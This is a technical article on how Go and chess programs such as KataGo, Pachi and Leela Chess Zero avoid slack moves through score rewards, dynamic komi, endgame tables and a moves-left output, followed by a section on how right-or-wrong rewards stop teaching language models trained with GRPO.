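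During training, KataGo set the komi for each starting position to its current estimate of the fair value, plus a small random change, typically about one point. A two-point mistake could then decide the game. An ordinary komi would have been a poor choice because, if Black wins comfortably at that komi, a perfect line and one that gives away two points both count as wins. KataGo adjusted the komi for a position as its estimate changed.

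Training started from KataGo's strongest existing network and ran for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the games started from positions in the problem, mostly ones taken from human solutions or from lines that KataGo itself had preferred. The rest were ordinary games, included to keep the network's normal play from getting worse. The training used no human evaluations of any move.

By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising human moves, including one of the strangest, which it found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo expected White to win by 1 or 2. Early human analysis supported the new moves but was not conclusive. In some lines, KataGo's estimates were still badly wrong until it had played further ahead, and in others it needed tens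 of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move.

The run doesn't show how much the fair komi contributed. KataGo also trained on the problem for a week, and it already gave some weight to the score when choosing moves. Jane Street did not repeat the training with a fixed komi, and described the run as informal and exploratory.

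## Adding a small reward for the margin: Pachi and KataGo

Dynamic komi and SAI's range of targets both change the score a program needs to win. Another repair keeps the real target and adds a small reward for the margin. If two moves win equally often, the program picks the one that scores more points. The reward has to be small, or the program will give up wins for points.

### Value scaling in Pachi

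Pachi applies this reward when it backs up the result of a simulated game. Baudiš calls the technique value scaling and credits it to another open-source program, Fuego. Instead of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Pachi backs up

value = 0.04 + 0.92·r + 0.04·(s / 40)

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and s is the final margin, limited to 40 points either way. Wins then have values from 0.96 to 1, and losses from 0 to 0.04.

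| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Win by 40 points or more | 1.000 |
| Win by 10 | 0.970 |
| Win by 1 | 0.961 |
| Loss by 1 | 0.039 |
| Loss by 40 or more | 0.000 |

In a single playout, any win scores over 0.92 more than any loss. But the search compares averages, so it can still favor a move that wins less often but by more points. Suppose one move always wins by 1 point, for an average of 0.961. Another wins by 40 points 97% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, for an average of 0.971. Pachi would choose the second move despite its 3% risk of losing. It would choose the first if the second won less than about 95.9% of the time.

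On average, one point of margin adds as much to Pachi's reward as 0.11 percentage points of win probability. That is too little to cause the worst errors of pure margin maximisation. In the earlier choice between move A, which wins 90% of the time by 1 point, and move B, which wins 40% of the time by 30, A's average reward is 0.869 and B's is 0.417.

Even this small reward can make slack moves much easier to detect. In the sigmoid model with b = 0.5, the final scores have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points around the expected margin. The next table gives the playouts per move a program needs to detect the loss of one point, at the same 95% standard as before.

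| Expected margin | Playouts with wins and losses only | Playouts with value scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 124 |
| 10 | 3,650 | 2,400 |
| 15 | 44,000 | 2,800 |
| 20 | 530,000 | 480 |

With a ten-point lead, the program occasionally loses a playout, and these losses create enough noise to hide most of the effect of the score. With a twenty-point lead, it wins nearly every playout, so this noise almost disappears and the lost point is easy to detect. These numbers come from the model, not from matches, and assume that the slack move lowers every final score by exactly one point.

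Value scaling also stops changing the reward once the margin exceeds 40 points. A program that receives six handicap stones, for example, starts roughly 80 points ahead. Most of its simulated games end in wins by more than 40 points, and all of those wins have a value of 1. This may be one reason Pachi still gained so much from dynamic komi in handicap games.

### KataGo's utility

KataGo uses a smoother curve and moves it to fit the position. For a game that ends with margin x, the utility is

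utility = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / w)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second, the score term, lies between −c and +c. The board width w is normally 19, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts for the current position. KataGo updates x₀ at the start of each search. In the main training run of his 2020 paper, Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

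During a search the final margin is still unknown, so KataGo has to estimate both terms:

1. The network predicts the chance of winning, p, which gives an expected value of 2p − 1 for the first term.
2. The network also predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final margin.
3. KataGo treats the margin as normally distributed and averages the score term over that distribution, using a table calculated in advance.
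4. It adds the two estimates and backs up the sum, which becomes part of the average V in the PUCT rule.

Near x₀, the slope of the score term is 2c/(πw). With c = 0.5 on a 19×19 board, this gives 0.0168 per point. The first term rises by 2 as the win probability goes from 0 to 100%, so one point of score is worth about 0.84 percentage points of win probability, nearly eight times as much as in Pachi. Thirty points away from x₀, the slope is smaller by a factor of 1 + (30/19)², or about 3.5, so one point of score is worth about 0.24 percentage points.

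A point is also worth less when the score is uncertain, because the average then includes more of the flatter parts of the curve. If the predicted margin has a standard deviation of 20 points, an extra point near x₀ is worth about 0.54 percentage points.

The score term matters most when the game is nearly decided. In the sigmoid model, giving away a point in an even game lowers the first term by about 0.245 and the score term by 0.016. Giving away a point still lowers the score term by 0.016 with a ten- or twenty-point lead, but it lowers the first term by only 0.0086 with a ten-point lead and 0.00006 with a twenty-point lead.

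KataGo's score term greatly reduces the amount of search needed. In the earlier PUCT example, the better move had a prior of 0.2 and the slack move a prior of 0.8. With a ten-point lead, the better move needs about 23,600 playouts to catch up under the win-or-loss objective alone, but about 2,800 with the score term. With a twenty-point lead, the number falls from about 500 million to 6,600.

KataGo can therefore still give away points if its search is short and the network gives the slack move a much higher prior. Repeated training should gradually correct this. In a position with a ten-point lead, the better move gets 42% of 1,600 playouts when the score term is included and 26% when it is not. The network learns to match these shares, so the score term raises the better move's prior faster.

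### Why the score term flattens too

The score term also saturates. If it were linear, it would again reward KataGo for gambling for large wins.

Suppose KataGo is certain to win whatever it does, and can play a move that gains 60 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 3. The move gains 3.3 points on average, so a linear reward would favour it. With c = 0.5, the arctan curve makes the successes add 0.040 to the average reward and the failures subtract 0.045, so KataGo avoids the gamble. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that KataGo would avoid such gambles and would not give too much weight to large but unlikely losses.

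As in Pachi, any win has a higher utility than any loss, but a chance of a larger win can outweigh some added risk of losing when utilities are averaged. Suppose KataGo's expected result is a 1-point win, which a safe move secures, while a risky move either wins by 30 points or loses by 1. With c = 0.5, the risky move has the higher average utility if it wins more than about 87% of the time. In Pachi, the threshold would be about 97%. KataGo's reward for the margin is therefore small compared with its reward for winning, but not negligible. Positions that offer such a choice are probably uncommon.

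Moving x₀ keeps the steep part of the curve near the expected result. If x₀ stayed at zero, another point at a 60-point lead would add only as much reward as 0.08 percentage points of win probability. With x₀ at 60, it adds as much as 0.84 percentage points. Pachi's formula gives no reward for another point at that lead.

Within one search, x₀ stays fixed, for the same reason that SAI fixes its range of targets.

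KataGo's use of a normal distribution can also distort the score term. Suppose a player wins by 10 points 80% of the time and loses by 50 the other 20%, when a large group dies. The mean margin is −2 and the standard deviation is 24. With x₀ at zero and c = 0.5, the exact average of the score term is about +0.046, but the normal distribution gives −0.019. The difference is equivalent to about three percentage points of win probability. It should shrink once the search reaches positions where it is clear whether the group survives. Wu used only the mean and standard deviation partly because this made it easier to reuse the search tree from one move to the next.

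### Predicting the score and the owner of each point

KataGo needs a predicted score to calculate the score term. Its network learns to predict the score and the owner of every point from the final boards of its self-play games.

To predict ownership, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each point on the board. A value of 1 means the player to move is certain to own the point at the end of the game, and −1 means the opponent is. On a 19×19 board, each finished game gives the network 361 ownership results to learn from, as well as the winner.

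The network predicts the score by outputting a probability for each of 842 possible margins, from −420.5 to 420.5. Training uses two penalties. The first depends only on the probability the network gave the exact final margin. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it also depends on how far off the prediction was. If a game ends with a margin of 5.5, the second penalty before weighting is 2 if the network put all its probability on 7.5, and 20 if it put it all on 25.5.

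The predictions can be quite uncertain even when the average margin looks comfortable. In an example position from Wu, the network's average predicted margin is about 6 points in White's favor, but its predicted chance of a White win is only 65%.

Work on programs like CGI had already shown that extra outputs could improve a network's predictions of the winner. Wu found a larger benefit in self-play and suggested an explanation, though he had no formal evidence for it. Suppose KataGo loses because the opponent captures a group that the network predicted would survive. The result alone doesn't show which part of the position the network evaluated wrongly, and it may take many such games for training to isolate the error. The ownership results show directly which stones died.

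These outputs are useful even if the search doesn't use them. Training the network to predict the score can improve its estimate of the winner, while the program still chooses moves only by their chance of winning.

### Tests of the targets and the objective

In Wu's 2020 comparison, KataGo reached 1329 Elo with the extra ownership and score training targets and 1139 without them. A player rated 190 points higher is expected to win about three games in four.

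This tests what the network learns to predict, and it doesn't show that the search should reward points. Predicting the score and rewarding it are hard to separate completely, because the score term needs a mean and standard deviation that a network without a score prediction cannot supply.

In a more direct test, reported in the 2019 version of the paper, Wu trained KataGo without the score term but kept the prediction targets. It learned more slowly than the full program. Another version, with neither the score term nor the targets, also learned noticeably less efficiently.

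Removing the score term also spread the policy targets over more moves, which made them less informative. Wu had expected this, because the score term lets the search distinguish between moves that win equally often. He had also hoped that playing for points would make the ownership results less noisy, but that effect was less clear.

In a summary that Jane Street published in 2019, Wu wrote that maximising score as a secondary objective sped up learning, at least as far as he had been able to test. He also reported that it let KataGo play reasonably in handicap games without any other special method, and linked to three example games. On the Computer-go mailing list, he said the benefit went against the intuition that programmers had developed from earlier MCTS programs.

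The result does not contradict that experience or the Leela Zero Score experiment, because those mostly involved programs that replaced the reward for winning instead of adding to it.

Wu's test is the best evidence that a small reward for the margin can help a program learn, because he removed only that reward. But the test covered only early training, up to about the level of an expert amateur. Wu warned that some of his techniques might need to be changed or dropped late in a longer run. In the 2019 experiments he lowered c from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.3 as the number of playouts increased.

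Faster learning also doesn't mean that the score term helps in a match. The term could produce a better network during training and still make the finished program win slightly less often when used to choose moves. SAI, for example, won less often against an equal opponent when it aimed for more points.

The 2020 version of the paper instead justifies the score term as a way to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and better in handicap games. With the term in place, KataGo's network rated about 76 Elo points above ELF OpenGo, Facebook's superhuman program, after 19 days and 4.2 million self-play games. This shows that the score term is compatible with very strong play, but not how much the term contributed.

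### Playing decided games to the end

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, resigned training games it considered lost. KataGo plays them out, with the smaller searches and reduced training data described earlier. For example, when the losing side's estimated chance of winning is 2.5%, KataGo keeps a position for training with 55% probability.

Wu gives several reasons for playing on instead of resigning. A program that resigns too early labels a game as lost when it might have won, so its developers have to check how often this happens. An unfinished game also has no final score or final ownership of the points for the network to learn from. With the smaller searches, playing on takes only slightly more computation than resigning.

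The score term makes these last moves more useful for training. SAI's developers had objected to CGI's training labels because slack moves distort the final score. In KataGo's games, each point still adds to a player's reward, so the final score is a better label, and the search can still give the network the best endgame moves to learn from.

KataGo does resign in the test games that decide whether a new network should replace the current one. A side resigns only after both networks have estimated its chance of winning at below 5% for five turns. The new network passes if it wins at least 100 of 200 games, regardless of the margins.

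### KataGo in matches

As of May 2024, resignation in KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, depends only on the win-or-loss part of the utility. KataGo resigns when this part stays below −0.90 for three turns, which corresponds to a win probability of 5%. If the score term counted too, the threshold would no longer correspond to a fixed win probability.

An optional setting stops KataGo from resigning when it is only a few points behind, such as ten or fewer. Late in a game, a program can be almost certain it will lose by half a point. A strong opponent would probably keep that lead, but a weaker one might still make a one-point mistake.

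The file also makes KataGo search less when it is winning easily. By default, it multiplies the amount of search by 0.4 above a threshold of 0.95, which reduces the file's limit of 500 visits per move to about 200. This is meant to make games more pleasant for human opponents, and the file recommends turning it off for controlled matches. It could also lead to more slack moves, since a short search relies more on the network's initial move probabilities.

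KataGo has a separate adjustment for handicap games. It infers from the handicap or komi that one player must be stronger, and plays more safely or more aggressively to suit. The file gives no figures for its claim that this "greatly improves handicap strength". A program that gives a large handicap estimates its chance of winning at near zero, a problem the score term can't fully solve. The adjustment helps because assuming a weaker opponent raises that estimate and makes the differences between moves larger. KataGo leaves the adjustment out when it analyses games, so that its estimates stay unbiased.

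These settings don't show how the score term affects KataGo's playing strength. Nobody seems to have published a match between the finished program and an otherwise identical version without the term.

The closest evidence on KataGo's endgame moves comes from Husna and Müller's *Analysing KataGo* (2025). They tested the program on endgames like those in *Mathematical Go*, again using an exact solver to find the best moves. They counted a move as minimax-optimal if it kept the best result available with perfect play. They also checked whether the move had the best incentive, meaning that it improved the position the most as measured by combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of such divided endgames.

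The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose each kind of move in positions where one incentive was better than all the others. The first set contains 125 positions from perfectly played endgames. The second set, which was easier, contains 345 positions based on parts of a single problem.

| Test | Best incentive | Minimax-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| First set, network alone | 82.4% | 92.6% |
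| First set, 100 visits of search | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Second set, network alone | 72.8% | 100% |
| Second set, 100 visits of search | 73.8% | 100% |

Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo seems to focus on finding any win and has not learned the small differences between moves. They observe that it often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

The test doesn't count slack moves, although this looks like slack play. A minimax-optimal move without the best incentive still leads to the best possible result if both sides play perfectly afterwards. The score term rewards the expected final margin, not the size of the local gain, so it gives no reason to avoid such a move. The better local move may still matter in practice if the opponent is likely to make a mistake later.

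As in the earlier half-point endgames, much larger searches did not help reliably. With the strong network, accuracy rose as visits increased from 100 towards 102,400, then began to fall. In one position, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one after a longer search. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they did not distinguish those moves from the winning ones. A reward for the margin cannot fix this kind of error, because it depends on the program correctly estimating which move scores more.

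## Chess programs that are winning but do not finish

A checkmate in chess counts the same whatever pieces are left, so there is no margin of victory to add to the reward, as KataGo does with points in Go. Slack moves in chess waste time instead. A program that gives every winning position the value 1 does not distinguish faster wins from slower ones, so it can move its pieces back and forth without getting closer to mate. The chess program SOLIS similarly sometimes chose a longer forced mate.

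### Mate in three or mate in five

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks at DeepMind to play chess without any search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, evaluate every legal move. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this number, c, to a win probability with the same kind of curve as in the Go examples:

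p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368·c))

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these mate scores to a win probability of 100%, so the training data no longer showed how many moves the win would take.

Their networks predict which of 128 equal bins the win probability falls into. Near an even position, one bin covers about 8.5 centipawns. The top bin covers everything from a lead of about 13 pawns to mate in one.

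In one game against a human, the smallest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues had a knight check that forced mate in three, but played another that forced mate in five. That did no harm in itself, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different plan on the next turn. They warn that such a game can end in a draw or even a loss, because small chances of a mistake accumulate. If a program has a 0.5% chance of a serious error on each move, its chance of making at least one is about 2.5% when the win takes five moves and 26% when it takes sixty.

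Failing to finish won games may have affected the network's ratings. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network reached 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations, one of which is that humans resign hopeless positions while programs play on, so the network has to finish the game. They did not test this, and the ratings of the two groups of players may not be comparable.

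They fixed this by using Stockfish again. If the five best moves all have predicted win probabilities above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the move that Stockfish ranks highest among them.

### Endgame tables and the fifty-move rule

Correcting the errors in the networks' estimates would not solve the problem, as endgame tables show. An endgame table stores the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. The most compact widely used ones are the Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man published in 2013 for up to six pieces, kings included. Tables for seven pieces followed in 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*.

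With king and rook against king, White can force mate in at most 16 moves. Suppose White has a king on c3 and a rook on a1, and Black's king is on d5. White moves the rook to b1, Black's king moves to e5, the rook returns to a1 and the king returns to d5. Every one of these positions is a win for White, so a table that stores only win, draw or loss gives no reason to reject either rook move. If both sides repeat these moves, the starting position occurs for the third time and Black can claim a draw.

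A program that avoids repetition can still fail to win because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. White has no pawn to move here and nothing to capture, so the count keeps rising until White gives mate. Mate takes at most 16 moves, so White can waste 34. After 35 wasted moves, a position that needs 16 more is a draw, but the table still lists it as a win because its entries are calculated with the count at zero. Mate with king, bishop and knight against king can take 33 moves, which leaves only 17 to waste.

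The Syzygy tables therefore come in two sets. The first stores the result and takes the fifty-move rule into account. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the documentation for the python-chess programming library, lists five possible values: win, draw, loss, "cursed win" and "blessed loss". In a cursed win, one side can force mate, but so slowly that the other can claim a draw first. A blessed loss is the same position from the losing side's point of view.

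The second set stores the distance to zero, the number of plies (moves by one player) until a capture or pawn move resets the count. A winning program picks a move with the shortest distance among those that keep the win. *shakmaty-syzygy 0.17.0* on docs.rs, the documentation for another library, notes that this guarantees progress. Captures are permanent and pawns never move backwards, so the count can reset only a limited number of times before the game ends.

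With king and rook against king, the winning side has no pawns to move and nothing to capture, so nothing resets the fifty-move count and the distance in the table is the distance to mate. Moving the rook to b1 and back would leave that distance unchanged after two moves, so a program following the table would choose a different move.

A program that minimizes only the distance to zero can delay mate. A mate in two takes three plies, but a pawn move resets the fifty-move count in one, so the program pushes the pawn if the position is still won afterwards. Rounding can also make the stored distances one ply too low. The tables avoid rounding where it would change the result, but a program that wastes another ply in a nearly drawn position may turn a win into a draw.

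ChessBase's *Fritz Help* explains that during a search, programs normally look up only the result in the endgame tables, and the result does not show how long a win will take. They use the distances to choose a move when the position on the actual board is in the tables.

A chess program with endgame tables can still be slow to finish a won game. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method, and is separate from the Go program Leela Zero. An option restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest distance to zero, but this is off by default. In *Leela endgame training?*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, a user complained that Leela played aimlessly with only three pieces on the board, even with the tables. Another user replied that it won these endings quite well, but only after a little shuffling and just before the fifty-move limit. He blamed the way the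 developers had used the tables to correct the results of training games. That is plausible, because labeling every won position "win" doesn't reward the network for winning sooner.

While the move limit is far away, wasting a move has no effect that the search can detect. As the limit gets closer, some lines in the search end in a draw, so the search gives different moves different values. A program that searches well can therefore shuffle its pieces for thirty moves and still win, much as a Go program can start to defend its lead once the lead has shrunk.

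### Discounting

Discounting can make a program choose faster wins. It multiplies the value of a result by a number slightly below 1 for every move it takes to get there. DQN, the Atari program, discounted later rewards in this way. At 0.99 per move, a win in 10 moves is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, and a win in 40 moves is worth 0.67, so each wasted move lowers the value of the win. Discounting also favors delaying a loss, because a loss in 40 moves is worth −0.67 and a loss in 10 is worth −0.90.

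The drawback of discounting is that a program may prefer a quick, risky win to a slow, certain one. Suppose it can either force a win in 40 moves or launch an attack that mates in 10 moves 80% of the time and otherwise leads to a draw. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, the attack has a value of 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 and the certain win has a value of 0.67, so the program attacks and draws a won game one time in five. It would attack whenever the chance of success was above 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If a failed attack lost in 10 moves instead of drawing, the threshold would be 87%.

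A weaker discount reduces this risk, but one weak enough to keep the program from gambling is too weak for a short search to detect. At 0.999 per move, the attack would have to succeed more than 97% of the time, but the difference between a win in 10 moves and a win in 11 falls from 0.009 at 0.99 to 0.001. In the earlier PUCT example, where the better move had a prior of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, the faster win would need about 21,000 playouts to catch up at 0.99 and about 1.8 million at 0.999.

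A chess program can safely prefer the shorter of two forced mates, because both are certain. Preferring the shorter win can be risky when the program only estimates that it is winning.

### Leela's moves-left head

In May 2020, Leela's developers announced a different fix in *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*. The network already predicted move probabilities and the game's result, and they added a third output, the moves-left head. It predicts how much longer the game will last, measured in plies according to Leela Chess Zero's *Glossary*. They hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce "shuffling". They also planned to use it while generating training games, so that the network would learn to prefer direct moves even when the search ignored the new output.

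The network learns from the length of games that were actually played, so its prediction is not a distance to mate. If the program used to shuffle for forty moves in some ending, those moves count toward the prediction. The prediction is still useful for comparing moves, as long as games tend to end sooner from positions closer to mate.

Leela's search chooses moves by the PUCT rule, as KataGo's does. Its network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest way to combine them, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, is to subtract the last from the first, so a certain win is 1 and a draw is 0. The average of these values below a move is called Q. The moves-left head adds a bonus, M, to the move's PUCT score. With the default settings in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, its size for a move that shortens a winning game is

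M = min(s · d, 0.03) · (1.65·q − 0.65·q²)

Here d is the number of plies by which the move is expected to shorten the game, s is a small constant, and q is the absolute value of Q for the position before the move. The second factor is 1 when the win is certain and smaller otherwise. The list gives only two decimals and shows the default for s as 0.00. If s is below 0.005, a move has to shorten the game by more than six plies to earn the full 0.03. When Leela is losing, the bonus goes to moves that make the game longer.

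The bonus differs from discounting mainly in that it cannot exceed 0.03, however many moves a faster win saves. It can offset a 3-percentage-point higher chance of a draw, but not the 20-point risk of the attack in the previous example.

The bonus is still large enough to guide a search. Suppose two moves have the same Q, the faster one has a prior of 0.2 and the slower one 0.8, and the bonus puts the faster one 0.03 ahead. With the default settings, Leela's exploration constant starts at 1.75 and rises with the number of playouts. After about 14,000 playouts, it would reach about 2.9 and the faster move would catch up in visits, which would never happen without the bonus.

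By default, the bonus applies only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. A Q of 0.80 could mean a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, or an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of drawing. Between these thresholds, move values usually differ enough to guide the search, and a preference for short games might do harm.

The developers changed this threshold several times. *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1* came with a network that had the new output, but set the threshold at 1.0, and since Q can't exceed 1, the bonus had no effect unless the user changed the setting. The developers later lowered the default to 0, which allowed the bonus in almost any position. Version 0.30, from 2023, raised it to 0.8 and made the effect start gradually instead of all at once, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*.

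This scheme still does not distinguish between moves in drawn positions. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, a thread started on Leela's Google group in April 2020, Warren Smith discussed a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen. He thought the move lost good chances of winning against a fallible opponent, though it was technically not a mistake if the position was a draw both before and after. With Q near zero, the moves-left bonus would not have applied.

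Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the moves-left head shortens Leela's games or how it affects playing strength. The nearest thing is a comment by Brian Richardson in the 2021 TalkChess thread *Lc0 Game Length*. He wrote, without giving figures, that the head did not appear to add playing strength but tended to reduce the "trolling" Leela was known for in endgames.

Other users' comments suggest why the gain in strength might be small. In the Google group thread, Dietrich Kappe said that Leela's endgame results were already quite good and that the games were "just ugly". Another participant, glbchess64, estimated that endgame tables added only about 10 Elo points, or a score of 51.4% instead of 50%. If perfect information about small endings adds so little, reaching mate sooner in endings that Leela already wins is unlikely to add much more. glbchess64 also recalled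 that an earlier attempt to make Leela's endgames look better had made it play less effectively.

Ruoss and colleagues had more reason to worry about unfinished wins because their networks did not search. Leela does search, so it can usually find the win again when a draw gets close, and its moves-left head may mainly save time and make its games less tedious to watch.

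## How right-or-wrong rewards stop teaching language models

When a Go program trains against itself, its opponent improves as fast as it does, so the games stay close to even. But when a language model trains on a fixed set of problems, it improves while the problems get no harder. Once it solves a problem nearly every time, it learns almost nothing more from being rewarded for correct answers to that problem.

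Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known solution or coding problems with tests. A rollout (one complete attempt at a problem) gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reasoning that led to the answer doesn't affect the reward.

### From marks to updates

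A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem in a batch, training does the following:

1. The current model produces a group of G rollouts, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker marks each rollout 1 or 0.
3. Each rollout gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group.
4. A policy-gradient update makes every token of a rollout more or less probable, according to its advantage.

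GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a value network like AlphaGo's:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose G is 8 and four rollouts are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

Now suppose seven of the eight rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or 0.331. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38. The wrong one has an advantage of −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65, which is as large in magnitude as the advantages of the seven correct rollouts combined.

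If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model's weights even though it has written eight complete answers. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one described in *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

### The chance of a mixed group

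A problem therefore affects the reward-driven part of the update only if its group contains both correct and wrong answers. If the model solves the problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the rollouts are correct and that all are wrong.

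If each rollout has probability p of being correct, the chance that a group of eight includes both right and wrong answers is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and 8% at p = 0.99. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates that about two thirds of groups give no signal at p = 0.95.

Larger groups help, but they take much more compute. At p = 0.99, doubling the group to 16 rollouts raises the chance of a mixed group to 15%. Raising it to 50% takes 69 rollouts, nearly all of them correct answers to a problem the model can already solve.

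### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

As a group becomes one-sided, its standard deviation falls, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. This only partly offsets the saturation.

Let D be the average gradient of log-probability over correct answers minus the same average over wrong ones. In other words, D is the direction that makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If GRPO only subtracted the group mean, the expected update would be

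(1 − 1/G) · p(1 − p) · D

The product p(1 − p) also determined how much a point was worth in the Go examples. With the division, the expected update from a group in which a share u of the rollouts is correct is √(u(1 − u)) · D. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives a matching limit on the size of the update, and this limit is highest when half of a group's rollouts are correct.

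The square root falls more slowly than the product, so the division helps considerably in very large groups. But a group of eight with both right and wrong answers has at most seven correct, so its standard deviation can't be lower than 0.331. The division therefore enlarges the advantages at most about 1.5 times as much as it does in an evenly split group. When all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is already zero, so the division can't enlarge it.

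The next table gives each expected update as a percentage of its own size at p = 0.5. The comparison holds D constant, though in practice D will vary from problem to problem.

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Update without division | Update with division, groups of 8 | Update with division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
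| 90% | 57% | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 95% | 34% | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 99% | 8% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 20% |

With groups of eight, the division makes little difference once the model solves a problem 99% of the time.

Measurements from real training also suggest a modest effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in mixed groups of eight, the division multiplied the advantages by an average of 2.84 for a set of hard problems on which the model improved slowly, and 2.43 for easy ones.

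### A limit for any reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which also covers rewards with many possible values. Let V be the model's expected reward on one problem, with rewards between −1 and 1. The size of its gradient satisfies

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

- L is the length of the answer in tokens.
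- γ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's raw next-token scores to a change in its weights, over all the answers it could be writing.
- σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model would give.

If L and γ stay bounded, the gradient vanishes as σ approaches zero. This happens even when the expected reward is far from the best possible, because V doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A model whose answers nearly all score −0.8 may have as little to learn from as one whose answers nearly all score 0.8.

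Policy gradients weight each answer by both its probability and its advantage. The common answers all score close to the average, so their advantages are near zero. A much better answer would have a large advantage, but it adds little to the expected gradient if the model almost never writes it.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, which is loose for long answers because L can be thousands of tokens. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ² equals p(1 − p), and the exact formula falls faster than the limit. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, σ^(2/3) in the limit drops to 34% of its starting value, while p(1 − p) in the exact formula drops to 4%.

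Razin and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPO, the method from which GRPO developed. Their limit has an extra term for how far the model has moved since the current round of updates began, so the term is zero at the start of each round. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a version of the limit for GRPO that is proportional to the standard deviation within the group.

Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of a whole batch rather than each problem's gradient separately, so a problem with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others, even after rescaling.

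Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice, using two now very old models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had low average rewards with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these inputs. Supervised training did much better on them because it shows the model a good answer directly, so its gradient doesn't depend on the model finding one itself.

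### How much of the training gives no signal

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. Of 16,882 recorded steps, 58.8% had groups whose rewards were all the same. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These groups used more than 46 million tokens.

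We would expect this rise if the model was saturating its problems. But the count combines all-correct and all-wrong groups, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from problems the model had already solved.

The share of training data that gives no signal varies with the task. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Liu, Qian and colleagues trained two small models to call software tools, and only about 20% of the problems gave any signal. They had already filtered the data, and for one of the models had removed problems that were too easy or too hard. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained a model to act over several steps, and about 42% of the groups of eight had zero advantage.

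Problems that a model has solved tend to stay solved. Over most of Liu and colleagues' training, if a problem's rollouts were all correct in one pass through the data, there was a more than 80% chance that they would all be correct in the next. For the model trained on longer, multi-turn tasks, the chance was above 90%. So most of the effort spent on these problems is predictably wasted.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. The model had already been trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. It solved 2,455 of the problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Their definition of saturation covers both groups, so 61% of the problems were saturated before further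 training began.

They then trained copies of the model on different sets of problems, with 16 rollouts per group, and tested them on five maths benchmarks:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| 2,147 problems solved 121–127 times | 40.7% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
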